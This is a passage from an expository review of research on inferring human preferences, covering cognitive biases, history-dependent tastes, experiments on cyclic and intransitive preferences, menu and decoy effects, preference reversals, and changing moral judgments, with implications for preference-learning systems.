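A learner could try to infer a person's type of bias instead of assuming it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, trained a neural network to imitate the way a person plans. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network only approximated planning, and the loss from that approximation outweighed the gain from learning the bias. They recommend combining data with what researchers already know about human biases.

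A learner can also intervene. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, first show why watching isn't enough. A diner who enjoys 60% of the meals at a restaurant, but remembers half of the bad ones as good, behaves exactly like a diner with an accurate memory who enjoys 80%. They then prove that a learner can detect confirmation bias, in which people discount bad results more heavily the more confident they already are. The learner arranges a run of bad results and sees whether the person gives up. A diner without the bias eventually stops going to the restaurant, while one with a strong enough bias keeps going back. One drawback is that the learner must deliberately give people bad experiences. The test also works only because the learner already knows what form the bias would take, and it can fail for biases that don't depend on confidence.

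### Tastes that depend on what came before

A change of mind isn't always a mistake. Armstrong gives the example of someone who prefers apples but would rather have an orange after eating apples all week. History is an awkward kind of context to record because there are so many possible histories. If someone eats one of three desserts each day, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible histories for a single week.

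A simple rule can cover all of them. Suppose cake, cookies and fruit start with scores of 3, 2.5 and 2, and each loses 2 points for each time the diner has had it in the past two days. The diner has cake on the first day. On the second day cake has fallen to 1, so they have cookies. On the third day cake is at 1 and cookies are at 0.5, so they have fruit. On the fourth day cake is back to 3, and the sequence repeats.

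If a learner only counts choices, it will find that the diner has each dessert equally often and seems to have no favourite. With the rule, it can predict every choice and also correctly serve cake after a few days without dessert. The rule is general because it applies every day, but the right dessert depends on the context. To find the rule, the learner must first treat recent meals as possibly relevant.

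### Asking about situations that have not happened

A learner can also ask people about contexts it has never observed. Armstrong proposes using "one-step hypotheticals", short prompts such as a question from a friend that make a person imagine and judge a situation. Nobody could ask every possible question, so an AI system would estimate what the person would think in response to each. The prompts must be brief, and each must be the first the person has heard in some period, perhaps a week, so that the system records the person's existing values rather than gradually changing them.

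The questions can concern matters the person has never considered, such as what rights Neanderthals should have if explorers found a surviving tribe. One reader objected that people might answer such a question at random and then defend the answer to appear consistent. Armstrong accepts that the questions will partly force a choice that could have gone the other way. He expects answers to vary with wording and timing, but not to be completely random, and he thinks the pattern of contradictions is informative. The method therefore produces more evidence about a person's preferences, but a learner must still resolve conflicts between them.

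Hypothetical questions are least reliable when the answer depends on how the person will feel later. Armstrong describes someone who wants an apple today and will want an orange tomorrow, but who believes today that they will want another apple. If asked today what they will want tomorrow, they would sincerely give the wrong answer. Armstrong takes such cases as a strong reason to assess people's preferences over time rather than at a single moment.

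The model used by Evans and colleagues shows one way this kind of mistake can happen. They distinguish "Sophisticated" people, who correctly predict their own future choices, from "Naive" people, who assume that they will weigh the options later as they do now. At the start of the walk, a Naive person compares a café worth 2 with a donut worth 1.5 and expects to make the same comparison at the door of the donut shop, so if a system asks where they will eat, they say the café. A Sophisticated person knows that they would choose the donut at the door, so they take the longer route.

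Asking the Naive person again at the door would predict more accurately what they will do, but might give a worse account of what they want. In the apples and oranges example, the later answer is better for both purposes, because nothing suggests that wanting an orange after a week of apples is a mistake. A system that has to shop today could buy one of each and let the person choose tomorrow.

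## Experiments on whether people's preferences are cyclic

Most of the cyclic preferences described so far are those of invented people, such as the diner, Fred and Maurice. Psychologists and economists have looked for cycles in real people's preferences since the 1950s, and they still disagree about how many they have found.

In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Each of the three partners came first on one criterion, second on another and last on the third. Anyone who always preferred the partner who was better on two of the three criteria would have a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Seventeen students had this cycle, and none had the reverse cycle.

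Each student made each choice only once, so mistakes could also explain the result. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, warns that mistakes need not produce as many cycles in one direction as in the other. Suppose everyone ranks the partners A, B, C from best to worst. They choose wrongly 5% of the time between A and B and between B and C, but 30% of the time between A and C, which they find hard to compare. About 27% of them would choose A over B, B over C and C over A, the same share May found, and only 0.2% would show the reverse cycle.

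### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) had people make the same choices many times. He wanted to find out whether an experimenter could reliably produce cycles, not how common they are. He started from a rule that people might use when the most important attribute is hard to judge precisely. They choose by that attribute if the options differ on it by more than some threshold, and otherwise by another attribute. For example, an employer might hire the more intelligent of two applicants, but hire the more experienced one if their IQs differ by only three points.

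Tversky designed five gambles to exploit this rule.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Suppose someone cares most about the chance of winning but ignores a difference of 1/24. They choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize, so they choose a over b, b over c, c over d, and d over e. But the chances of winning in a and e differ by 4/24, which is too much to ignore, so they choose e over a. Their preferences therefore form a cycle.

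Tversky showed each gamble's chance of winning as a black slice of a disc, without numbers, to make small differences hard to see. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who tended to choose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles but the better chance of winning between a and e. Over five weekly sessions, they made every comparison 20 times, and after each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80%, and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, and by Tversky's test the violation was statistically significant for five of them.

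The cycles depended on how far apart the gambles' chances and prizes were. Tversky screened another 36 students in a similar way, using three sets of gambles. Thirteen showed the pattern with the original set, but only six did when he doubled the gaps between the chances of winning, and eight when he cut the gaps between the prizes from 25 cents to 10.

In a second experiment, Tversky asked 36 undergraduates which of two fictional college applicants they would admit, given scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. He told them that ability should matter most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. Fifteen seemed to follow the threshold rule, and they came back to judge new applicants whose scores he had spaced to suit their thresholds. Cycles appeared in 31% of the sets of three applicants. The threshold rule predicted 30%, and rankings with some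 random variation predicted 20%.

None of these students had noticed that their choices were intransitive, and a few firmly denied that they could be. When shown the record, one of them said "I must have made a mistake somewhere." But when Tversky explained the threshold rule, the same student called it "a reasonable way to make choices." The student evidently wanted both to follow the rule and to be consistent, so asking people about their meta-preferences would not have settled which of the two a learner should respect.

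People can also have cyclic preferences without ignoring anything. Tversky described a second model, in which a person compares two options one attribute at a time, gives each difference a weight, and adds up the results. Baumann's scores for Fred's lunch work this way. Tversky proved that if the options have three or more attributes, some set of options will produce a cycle unless the weight of every difference is proportional to its size.

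### A cycle or a changing ranking?

Tversky counted a student as preferring whichever of two gambles they chose more than half the time. The diner whose tastes change with the day would count as having cyclic preferences under this rule, despite having a consistent ranking on each day.

Regenwetter and colleagues replaced the test of weak stochastic transitivity with one that such a diner passes. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the percentages for the three choices cannot add up to more than 200, however often a person switches between rankings. The diner makes each of these choices two thirds of the time, for a total of exactly 200. Someone who chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and C over A 30% would have a total of 210, which no mixture of rankings can produce. This person would pass the original test, since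 they usually choose A over C.

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the new test to Tversky's eight students, six exceeded the limit at least once, but only one did so by a statistically significant margin. The student whose percentages appear above exceeded it for six sets of three gambles, but the highest total was only 215, and each percentage came from 20 choices. If the student had been switching between rankings, chance would have produced a result at least this far from the limit about a third of the time. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected an error in Tversky's original test and found that only one of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant.

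Regenwetter and colleagues also tested 107 datasets that pooled the choices of many people, including May's students. Four showed significant violations, slightly fewer than expected by chance. This is weak evidence about individuals, because a group can pass the test even if some of its members have cyclic preferences.

Regenwetter and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 18 students from the University of Illinois, without screening anyone. Each student chose between Tversky's gambles with prizes adjusted for inflation, between gambles with equal average winnings, and between gambles for goods such as coffee and film rentals. Each student saw every pair 20 times. Of the 54 sets of results, only two violated the limit significantly, and both came from the same student. The researchers concluded that there was little evidence of cyclic preferences.

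### What the percentages hide

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum replied to their paper in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011). He agreed that the evidence for cycles was weak but objected that their test could miss real ones. The table adapts two of his examples. Two people each compare A, B and C in 100 separate rounds.

| Preferences in one round | First person | Second person |
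|---|---|---|
| A over B over C | 33 rounds | none |
| B over C over A | 34 rounds | none |
| C over A over B | 33 rounds | none |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | none | 66 rounds |
| B over A, C over B, A over C | none | 34 rounds |

The first person has a ranking in every round, and the second has a cycle. But both choose A over B, B over C, and C over A about two thirds of the time, so both pass the test. To tell them apart, a researcher has to look at which choices each person made in the same round. Nobody can do this for Tversky's students, because only their percentages survive.

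The test can also be wrong in the opposite direction, because Regenwetter and colleagues allowed for changes of ranking but not for errors. Suppose a person has one fixed ranking of A, B, C but chooses wrongly 10% of the time between A and B, 10% between B and C, and 30% between A and C. This person will choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and C over A 30% of the time, which the test would count as violating transitivity.

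Their calculations also assumed that each choice was independent of the choices before it. Birnbaum checked this in the data from the Illinois students and found that, for 15 of the 18, rounds close together in time resembled each other more than rounds further apart. These students' preferences seem to have drifted during the experiment instead of changing at random from one choice to the next.

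### Separating error from preference

In Birnbaum's own method, people make the same choice twice within a short session. Birnbaum assumes that their preferences don't change during the session, so any reversal must come from an error. A person reverses their choice when they make an error on exactly one of the two attempts. If the probability of an error on each attempt is e, the probability of a reversal is 2e(1 − e).

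Suppose someone chooses between X and Y twice in each of 100 sessions. They pick X both times in 65 sessions, pick Y both times in 17, and reverse their choice in 18. An 18% reversal rate means the error rate e is 10%. The other two numbers then fit someone who really preferred X in 80 sessions and Y in the other 20. They would pick X twice in about 65 of the 80 sessions, and would almost never pick X twice by mistake in the other 20.

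A test for cycles applies the same idea to three pairs. The person makes six choices in a session, so there are 64 possible patterns of choices. The researcher estimates an error rate for each pair, and the proportion of sessions in which the person had each of the six possible rankings and two possible cycles. If the model fits much worse when the researcher sets the proportions for both cycles to zero, the person probably had a cyclic preference at least some of the time.

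With gambles like Tversky's, this method finds very few cycles. Birnbaum and Roman Gutierrez tested 327 people in 2007, using prizes 100 times as large as Tversky's. They estimated that about 1% had a real cycle among three of the gambles.

They also found evidence against the threshold rule. About 95% of participants preferred a 5% chance of $4.25, and otherwise $3.25, to a 5% chance of $7.25, and otherwise $1.25. When the chance of the larger amount rose from 5% to 95% in both gambles, only 7% still preferred the first one. A person following the threshold rule would make the same choice both times, because they would ignore a chance that is the same in both gambles. Birnbaum suspects that any real cycles in Tversky's experiment came from an optical illusion, in which two slightly different discs looked identical. A learner should attribute a cycle of that kind to the person's eyesight,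 not to their values.

### Cycles that survive the error model

Different gambles produced stronger evidence. In an experiment Butler and Pogrebna published in 2018, each gamble had three equally likely prizes. Birnbaum later used four of their sets of gambles with prizes in dollars, and the colour of a marble drawn from an urn determined the prize. One of the sets looked like this.

| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
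|---|---|---|---|
| X | $15 | $15 | $3 |
| Y | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Z | $27 | $5 | $5 |

X pays more than Y on two of the three colours, Y pays more than Z on two, and Z pays more than X on two. Someone who always picks the gamble that is more likely to pay more will therefore prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, which is a cycle. This is the same majority rule the diner used, applied to colours instead of criteria.

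In the 2018 experiment, 100 people made every choice in 11 such sets twice. Birnbaum reanalysed the data with his error model and estimated that 11% of the preference patterns were the cycle that majority rule predicts and about 18% were the reverse cycle. The cycles were statistically significant in four of the 11 sets. Regret could explain the reverse cycle. A person who gives extra weight to large differences will choose Z over Y because they would regret missing the $27.

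These figures describe a group, so they could mean that everyone occasionally has cyclic preferences or that a few people usually do. To find out, Birnbaum gave 24 undergraduates the four sets that had produced the most cycles. Each student made every choice 60 times in 30 sessions, all within two hours. He excluded two students who seemed to be answering at random.

Seven of the remaining 22 students had statistically significant cycles at least part of the time. Three had the cycle that majority rule predicts. One of them had it about 95% of the time, and another had it almost always in two of the four sets but had a ranking in the other two. Four students had the reverse cycle, between 8% and 33% of the time. Even so, 20 of the 22 had a ranking more often than any cycle.

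The third student with the majority-rule cycle most clearly illustrates Birnbaum's objection to the earlier test. For 21 sessions this student's choices were mixed. In the last eight, all 192 choices followed the cycle, so they were very unlikely to be errors. But when Birnbaum combined all 30 sessions, the student's percentages stayed well within the limit of 200 in every set, so the test used by Regenwetter and colleagues would have found no violation.

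The simplest form of the error model, which Birnbaum used here, assumes that an error is equally likely whichever option the person really prefers. The model also fitted three of the 22 students poorly, including the one whose choices became perfectly cyclic, though that student's raw choices are convincing evidence of a cycle without the model.

### Using response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues don't need to specify how errors arise, because they rely on the well-established finding that people decide faster when they have a stronger preference. If a person really prefers X to Y, their occasional choices of Y should mostly happen when the two seem about equally good, and should therefore be slow.

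They turn this into a strict condition that counts only the choices a person made within a given time limit, such as one second. If the person chose X at least as often as Y under every possible limit, and more often under some, then the person prefers X. The proof holds for any pattern of errors that does not favour one option on average. If the condition holds for each successive pair in a loop of options, the person has cyclic preferences that such errors cannot explain.

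The condition also deals with people who switch between rankings. Suppose the diner scores the desserts as follows.

| Day | Cake | Cookies | Fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Saturday | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The diner chooses cake over cookies on two of the three days, but cake scores only one point higher each time. On Wednesdays cookies score two points higher, so the diner decides faster. Most of the fastest choices are for cookies, but most choices overall are for cake, so the condition does not hold and the method correctly yields no preference between the two. With other scores the condition might hold for some of the pairs, but it could never hold for every pair in the loop, because the diner's average scores always form a ranking.

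Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing sets of data. In one, 60 people each made 960 choices between lotteries. In the other, 30 people each made 200 choices while lying in a brain scanner. The scanner study used lotteries that ranged from a 29% chance of $500 to a 41% chance of $400, in an experimental currency worth a hundredth of a euro per dollar. One participant made these choices:

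- a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425, 65% of the time
- a 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450, 90% of the time
- a 35% chance of $450 over a 41% chance of $400, 60% of the time

The response times confirmed all three preferences, so this counts as a real cycle. Another participant appeared to have a similar cycle, with percentages of 55, 80 and 60, but the response times did not confirm the last preference, so that cycle could be the result of error.

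In the latest version of the paper, from May 2024, the method could establish every preference in 21% of the possible loops in the larger study and 54% in the scanner study. For the average participant, 19% of those loops were cyclic in the larger study (individuals ranged from 2% to 40%) and 14% in the scanner study (0% to 50%). The method cannot determine whether the loops in which it could not establish every preference are cyclic.

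The most common cycles ran in the opposite direction to Tversky's. People repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, and then accepted a much worse chance for a lot more money. His threshold rule could explain this only if the prize were the more important attribute.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues regard their results as conclusive, but their proof assumes that each person's choice rates and response times are known exactly. In the scanner study, researchers had to estimate them from 20 choices per pair. The last preference in the participant's confirmed cycle rests on 12 choices out of 20, and random choices would favor that option at least as often a quarter of the time. Some of the cycles in the total may be due to chance because the sample is small, even if the method handles every kind of error within a single choice.

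### Which rule produces the cycles?

*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) compared two explanations for cycles in people's choices between Tversky's gambles, using his data and data from four later experiments, including the one with the Illinois students. One was a version of the threshold rule that allows for some randomness. The other was a simplified form of Tversky's second model, in which people weigh the difference in prize against the difference in chance.

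Their models made predictions for only some participants. For two thirds of those, a model that predicts violations of weak stochastic transitivity fit the choices well and better than the alternatives. For about a fifth of all participants, the weighing model did better than the threshold rule. In most cases where there was strong evidence for a version of the weighing model that predicts cycles, there was also strong evidence against transitive models.

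The two explanations have different implications for a system meant to help people. A person who follows the threshold rule has overlooked that small differences add up, and might choose differently if the system pointed this out. The same reminder may change nothing for a person who weighs every difference, because they have already taken the small ones into account.

These results are hard to reconcile with Birnbaum's estimate of 1%. Part of the difference comes from how each side treats errors. Ranyard and colleagues report that, across the four later experiments, earlier analyses had found strong evidence against any mixture of rankings for about a quarter of participants. But a person with a single ranking and uneven error rates can also produce choice percentages that no mixture of rankings could produce, as the example with percentages of 90, 90 and 30 shows. None of the four experiments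 was designed around Birnbaum's method, which measures error by repeating choices within a short session.

### From gambles to values

Researchers use gambles because they can pay out real prizes, change a single number at a time, and ask for the same choice dozens of times. Without that repetition they could not separate cycles from errors. But people can't repeatedly choose a career or a spouse in an experiment, so these methods do not work for the decisions that matter most to them. May's study of partners and Tversky's study of college applicants are closer to such decisions, but the choices were hypothetical, and people made each one only a few times.

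The experiments also give little evidence of how often cycles occur in daily life. Tversky spaced his gambles to provoke cycles and selected the students who were most likely to have them, and Birnbaum picked the four sets that had already produced the most. A learner that started from their figures would probably overestimate how often cycles occur in ordinary choices. Tversky's students also had little to lose by using a quick rule, because the average winnings from his best and worst gambles differed by only 37 cents.

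Long, repetitive tasks may encourage such rules. Birnbaum included some choices in which one option was plainly better, such as a gamble paying $10, $9 or $8 depending on the colour, against a guaranteed $8. Five of the 22 students picked the worse option more than half the time, and two of them did so every time. All five usually preferred the gamble with the narrowest range of prizes. They had probably settled on "take the safe one" and stopped comparing the amounts. Their choices are therefore poor evidence that they wanted less money, and a cycle that comes from a similar shortcut may be equally poor evidence of what a person values.

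The experiments with gambles show that a person can repeat a cycle too consistently for error to explain it. A learner that treats every cycle as noise will model such people incorrectly. But their choices alone do not show whether they would stand by the cycle if someone pointed it out.

Cycles also appear in choices between products, sometimes because information is missing. *Incomplete Information Consumer Choice* reports that buyers rely more on features that every option lists than on features that only some list. Suppose one laptop lists its weight and battery life, a second its weight and screen quality, and a third its screen quality and battery life. The first is lighter than the second, the second has a better screen than the third, and the third has a longer battery life than the first. A buyer who compares each pair on the feature both laptops list can then prefer the first to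 the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. An assistant could remove this cycle by finding the missing specifications, without overruling any of the buyer's preferences.

### Judging each option as a whole

Tversky predicted in 1969 that how information is arranged would affect whether people's preferences form cycles. He compared two kinds of political campaign. In one, each candidate appears separately to give their views on every issue, so voters tend to form an overall opinion of each candidate. In the other, all the candidates discuss one issue at a time, so voters tend to compare them issue by issue. Comparing candidates issue by issue can produce a cycle, whereas forming overall opinions can't because they work like scores.

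*Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice*, published in *Psychological Review* in July 2026, supports this prediction. The study used the statistical test that Regenwetter and colleagues recommend and showed each choice on a single screen. In three experiments, including a preregistered replication, participants differed a great deal, but they were much more likely to have transitive preferences when the display made it easier to judge each option as a whole. An earlier abstract on the same comparison, *Violations of choice transitivity depend on “within-attribute” vs. “within-alternative” processes*, reports that students had more cycles when the screen grouped information by attribute than when it grouped the same information by option.

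Experiments with products support the same conclusion. According to *holistic versus analytical processing preference transitivity*, which reports four experiments, participants made more transitive choices after thinking about three people who would like each product than after thinking about three of its features. They were also more consistent when they considered why they would buy a product instead of how they would use it, and when they were choosing for the distant future.

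At least some cycles therefore depend on how people compare the options, not only on what they want. A system that collects preferences could reduce the number of cycles by describing each option in full before asking for a choice. As Tversky pointed out, though, comparing one attribute at a time makes it obvious when one option is at least as good as another in every respect, which people can miss if they judge each option separately. The students who took a certain $8 over a gamble that paid at least $8 on every colour would have seen their mistake if they had compared the prizes colour by colour.

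## Experiments on how choices change with the menu, the wording and the moment

People's choices depend on how a screen arranges the information, and they can also change when a third option becomes available, when people are asked to name a price instead of choosing, or when they are hungry. Some of these changes have good reasons and others look like mistakes, so a system that learns from choices needs a way to determine which changes to act on.

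### The attraction effect

An option that almost nobody wants can make a similar but better option more popular. Marketing researchers call this the attraction effect and the unwanted option a decoy. Huber, Payne and Puto demonstrated it in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982) with 153 business students, who chose among products such as cars, restaurants and beers. One six-pack cost $1.80 and was rated 50 out of 100 for quality, while another cost $2.60 and was rated 70. A decoy might cost $1.80 and be rated 40, which makes it worse than the other $1.80 beer but still cheaper than the $2.60 one. Only about 2% of choices went to decoys, but adding one raised the share of the option it resembled by an average of 9 percentage points.

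Fixed rankings cannot produce this result. Someone with a fixed ranking who passed over the $1.80 beer when there were two on offer would still prefer the other one after a third was added. New options should therefore only take buyers away from existing ones, a condition known as regularity. The effect was smaller when Huber and colleagues compared each person's own choices. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the share of the favoured options was only 3 percentage points lower, perhaps because some students repeated their earlier answers.

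Later researchers have often failed to find the attraction effect. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, argue that it depends on describing options with numbers. They ran 19 studies in which people could see, taste or recognise at least one feature of the options, and did not find the effect in any of them. Some decoys seemed to make the better option they resembled less popular. When the researchers added a cup of watered-down grape Kool-Aid to a choice between grape and cherry, the share who chose normal grape fell from 53% to 39%.

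Researchers also kept the options the same and changed only how the chances were presented. People chose between a 73% chance of winning $197 and a 28% chance of winning $516, and the decoy was a 23% chance of winning $507. When participants read the chances as numbers, adding the decoy doubled the share who chose the $516 gamble, from 14% to 28%. When they saw the chances as shaded areas on a wheel, the share rose only from 24% to 26%. According to *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, visual options rarely produce the decoy effect in people, although they do produce it in animals. The effect can also vary between products. In *Impacts of Visualizations on Decoy Effects*, decoys raised the favoured option's share from 54% to 65% overall but made no significant difference to choices between phone data plans.

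Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, think that many of the failures have a simpler cause. People may compare options in pairs and count each option's wins. Two equally good options tie with each other. If one beats the decoy and the other only ties with it, the first leads by one win to none. If both beat the decoy, each has one win and the decoy makes no difference. This can happen when people judge which of several rectangles is largest, because a decoy with an area of 40 loses to any rectangle with an area of 50. Rath and colleagues found no overall effect with rectangles laid out in a triangle, but they did find one with star shapes, where the decoy lost much more clearly to one option than to the other.

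Their explanation keeps the attraction effect but narrows it. They also mention a study of films that met all the conditions earlier researchers had proposed and still found no effect. A learner therefore shouldn't assume that every inferior item on a menu has changed what people chose.

### Compromise and similarity

Adding an extreme option can make the middle one more popular, which is called the compromise effect. In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky asked people to choose between Minolta cameras priced at $170 and $240, and half chose each. When another group could also choose a $470 model, 22% took the cheapest camera, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive.

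Adding the $470 camera cut the cheapest camera's share by more than half, though one might expect it to take buyers mainly from the $240 camera, which is closer to it in price and quality. Fixed rankings could explain this only if many people liked the $470 camera best and the $240 camera least, which would be an odd order. Simonson and Tversky suggest that people give more weight to an option's disadvantages than to its advantages. The middle camera has only small disadvantages compared with either of the others, while each extreme has a large one.

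In the similarity effect, a new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles. Simonson and Tversky's petrol experiment shows this pattern at one price and the opposite pattern at another. Each row of the table comes from a different group of 50 to 56 people.

| Price of 90-octane fuel | 87 octane, $1.01 | 90 octane | 93 octane, $1.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.14 | not offered | 67% | 33% |
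| $1.14 | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| $1.08 | not offered | 68% | 32% |
| $1.08 | 27% | 64% | 9% |

When the middle fuel cost $1.14, adding the cheapest fuel reduced the middle fuel's share of choices by 44 percentage points and the 93-octane fuel's share by only 4. When the middle fuel cost $1.08, its share fell by only 4 percentage points, and the 93-octane fuel's share fell by 23. Simonson and Tversky attribute the difference to how good a deal the middle fuel seems. At $1.14, the first three points of octane cost 13 cents and the next three cost only 7, so the middle fuel looks overpriced. At $1.08, these figures are reversed. The groups were small, and only some of the differences in this experiment and a similar one with computers were statistically significant.

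Unlike the other two effects, the similarity effect does not require anyone's preferences to depend on the menu. Drivers who want cheap fuel will choose 90 octane over 93, then switch to 87 when it is offered, without changing their ranking. But a learner that gives each fuel one score and assumes Boltzmann rationality cannot reproduce the effect, because under that assumption a new fuel cannot change the ratio between the other two. The 52% of people who didn't take the 87-octane fuel would have split about 35 to 17 in favour of 90 octane, but they split 23 to 29.

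### When the menu carries information

Some menu effects are sensible because one option gives information about another. Srivastava and Schrater, in *Rational inference of relative preferences*, analyse an old example from decision theory. A diner offered salmon or steak chooses salmon, then switches to steak when the waiter mentions that the restaurant also has frog legs. The diner had suspected that the cook would ruin a steak, but a restaurant that serves frog legs probably has a good chef.

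Suppose that salmon has a desirability of 0.7 and steak 0.3 in a cheap restaurant, and the other way round in a good one. If p is the probability that this restaurant is cheap, then:

Desirability of salmon = 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p)

Desirability of steak = 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p)

Steak is better whenever p is below one half. If seeing frog legs on the menu convinces the diner that p is 0.2, steak scores 0.62 and salmon 0.38. A learner can predict this from the rule that the diner likes steak from a good cook, without needing a separate preference for every menu.

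*Learning What to Want* extends this kind of inference to the attraction effect. If people aren't sure how good an option is, remembering that it beat a decoy is some evidence in its favour. But Simonson and Tversky found a similar effect even when the menu gave people no new information. They showed everyone five microwave ovens before asking them to choose from a subset. When people chose between a mid-priced Panasonic at 35% off and a cheaper Emerson, 43% picked the Panasonic. That share rose to 60% when the menu also included a larger Panasonic at only 10% off.

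Prices people had seen earlier also affected their choices. When extra computer memory cost $2 per kilobyte, 52% of participants who had just seen it at $4 chose the computer with more memory, compared with only 18% of those who had seen it at 50 cents. This could be reasonable, since the earlier prices help to show whether $2 is a good deal. But the effect also appeared with gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or CDs, where seeing other exchange rates gives people no reason to value a free book or CD differently. When each coupon replaced $10 of cash, 73% of people took the gift with more cash if the rate in their earlier choices had been $5 per coupon, but only 47% did if it had been $15.

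### Choosing a bet and naming its price

The way someone asks about two options can also reverse the answer. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, studied pairs of bets like these:

- Safe bet: 35 chances in 36 of winning $4, otherwise a loss of $1
- Long shot: 11 chances in 36 of winning $16, otherwise a loss of $1.50

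The safe bet and the long shot have almost the same average winnings, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

Combining people's choices with their selling prices produces a cycle. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but would sell the safe bet for as little as $4 and the long shot for no less than $6. They then seem to prefer the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to $5, and $5 to the safe bet.

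In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the result. They suspected, among other things, that people had been careless because little money was at stake. But when participants played for real money, those who chose the safe bet priced the long shot higher 70% of the time, compared with 56% when the bets were hypothetical.

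Most of these people probably don't have cyclic preferences. In *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990), Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman also had people choose between each bet and a sum of money. They attributed only about a tenth of the reversals to cycles in those choices. In about two thirds, people had overpriced the long shot, pricing it above a sum that they chose over the bet. A learner that combines prices and choices in one record will therefore find many cycles that appear in neither the prices nor the choices alone. Recording which question each answer came from removes those cycles, but the learner still needs a way to choose between conflicting answers.

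### Hunger now and hunger later

In *Predicting Hunger*, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack to receive a week later. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when people are usually hungry. The snack would arrive at one of the same two times of day. The table gives the share who chose an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar, over a piece of fruit.

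| State when choosing | Snack arrives when hungry | Snack arrives after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

Expecting to be hungry when the snack arrived raised the share by 30 to 36 percentage points, and expected hunger is a sensible reason to order something more filling. Being hungry at the time of choosing also raised it, by 16 to 22 points, although that hunger would be gone by the time the snack arrived and so was no good reason to order a more filling one.

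Read and van Leeuwen let people choose again when the snacks arrived, and many who had ordered fruit switched to something unhealthy. As with the donut shop and the vegetarian café, people may not endorse their later choice.

### Preferences that grow with repetition

People may also come to prefer an option because they have chosen it before. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, tested this with abstract symbols that paid small sums of money. Symbols A and C each paid out 70% of the time, but during training A was paired with B, which paid out 50% of the time, and C with D, which paid out 20% of the time. People chose C over D more consistently than A over B because D was so much worse. When they later had to choose between A and C for the first time, 73% chose C.

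In another version, D paid out 40% of the time, and people saw the pair with A 50 times but the pair with C only 30 times. They therefore chose A more often during training, and afterwards only 29% preferred C. C was still paired with a weaker option than A was, so its appeal in the original version probably didn't come only from looking good next to D.

Wagner and colleagues explain both results with a simple model in which each option has a learned value plus a repetition bias. When a person chooses an option, its bias moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1, while the bias of the rejected option moves the same fraction of the way towards 0. If the fraction is one tenth, choosing an option ten times in a row raises its bias from 0 to about 0.65. This model fit the choices better than the alternative models in most of the 15 datasets, which covered about 700 people. In *Cognitive computational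 model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025) found a similar bias towards repeated sequences of actions among 70 participants.

The extra training with A also gave people more evidence about it, so some may have chosen it out of caution. Wagner and colleagues found that people were more certain about the value of options they had chosen often. But caution cannot explain why people in an earlier study sometimes preferred symbols that could only lose money to symbols that could win it. In every such case, people had chosen the losing symbol more often than the winning one during training, when the losing symbol was paired with an even worse one.

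People also gave higher ratings to the options they had chosen more often. If a system keeps offering the same product and a person keeps accepting it, both their choices and their ratings may come to favour that product, even if it is no better than the alternatives.

### Moral judgments over two weeks

Moral judgments also change from one day to the next. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The participants knew eight things about each patient, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and how many violent crimes they had committed. The analysis covered 404 people who completed at least three sessions within two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six pairs of patients came up twice in every session.

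On average, people changed their answers to the repeated pairs between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were more consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient than when the facts were evenly divided. These figures combine changes of mind with slips. Because each pair came up twice in a session, Birnbaum's method of measuring errors could help separate the two.

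Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session. About 150 people had less consistent answers and less consistent models than the typical participant. For this group, a model trained on one session usually made more errors as time went on. If their answers had varied only at random, the error rate would have stayed about the same, so some of these people probably changed how they judged the cases.

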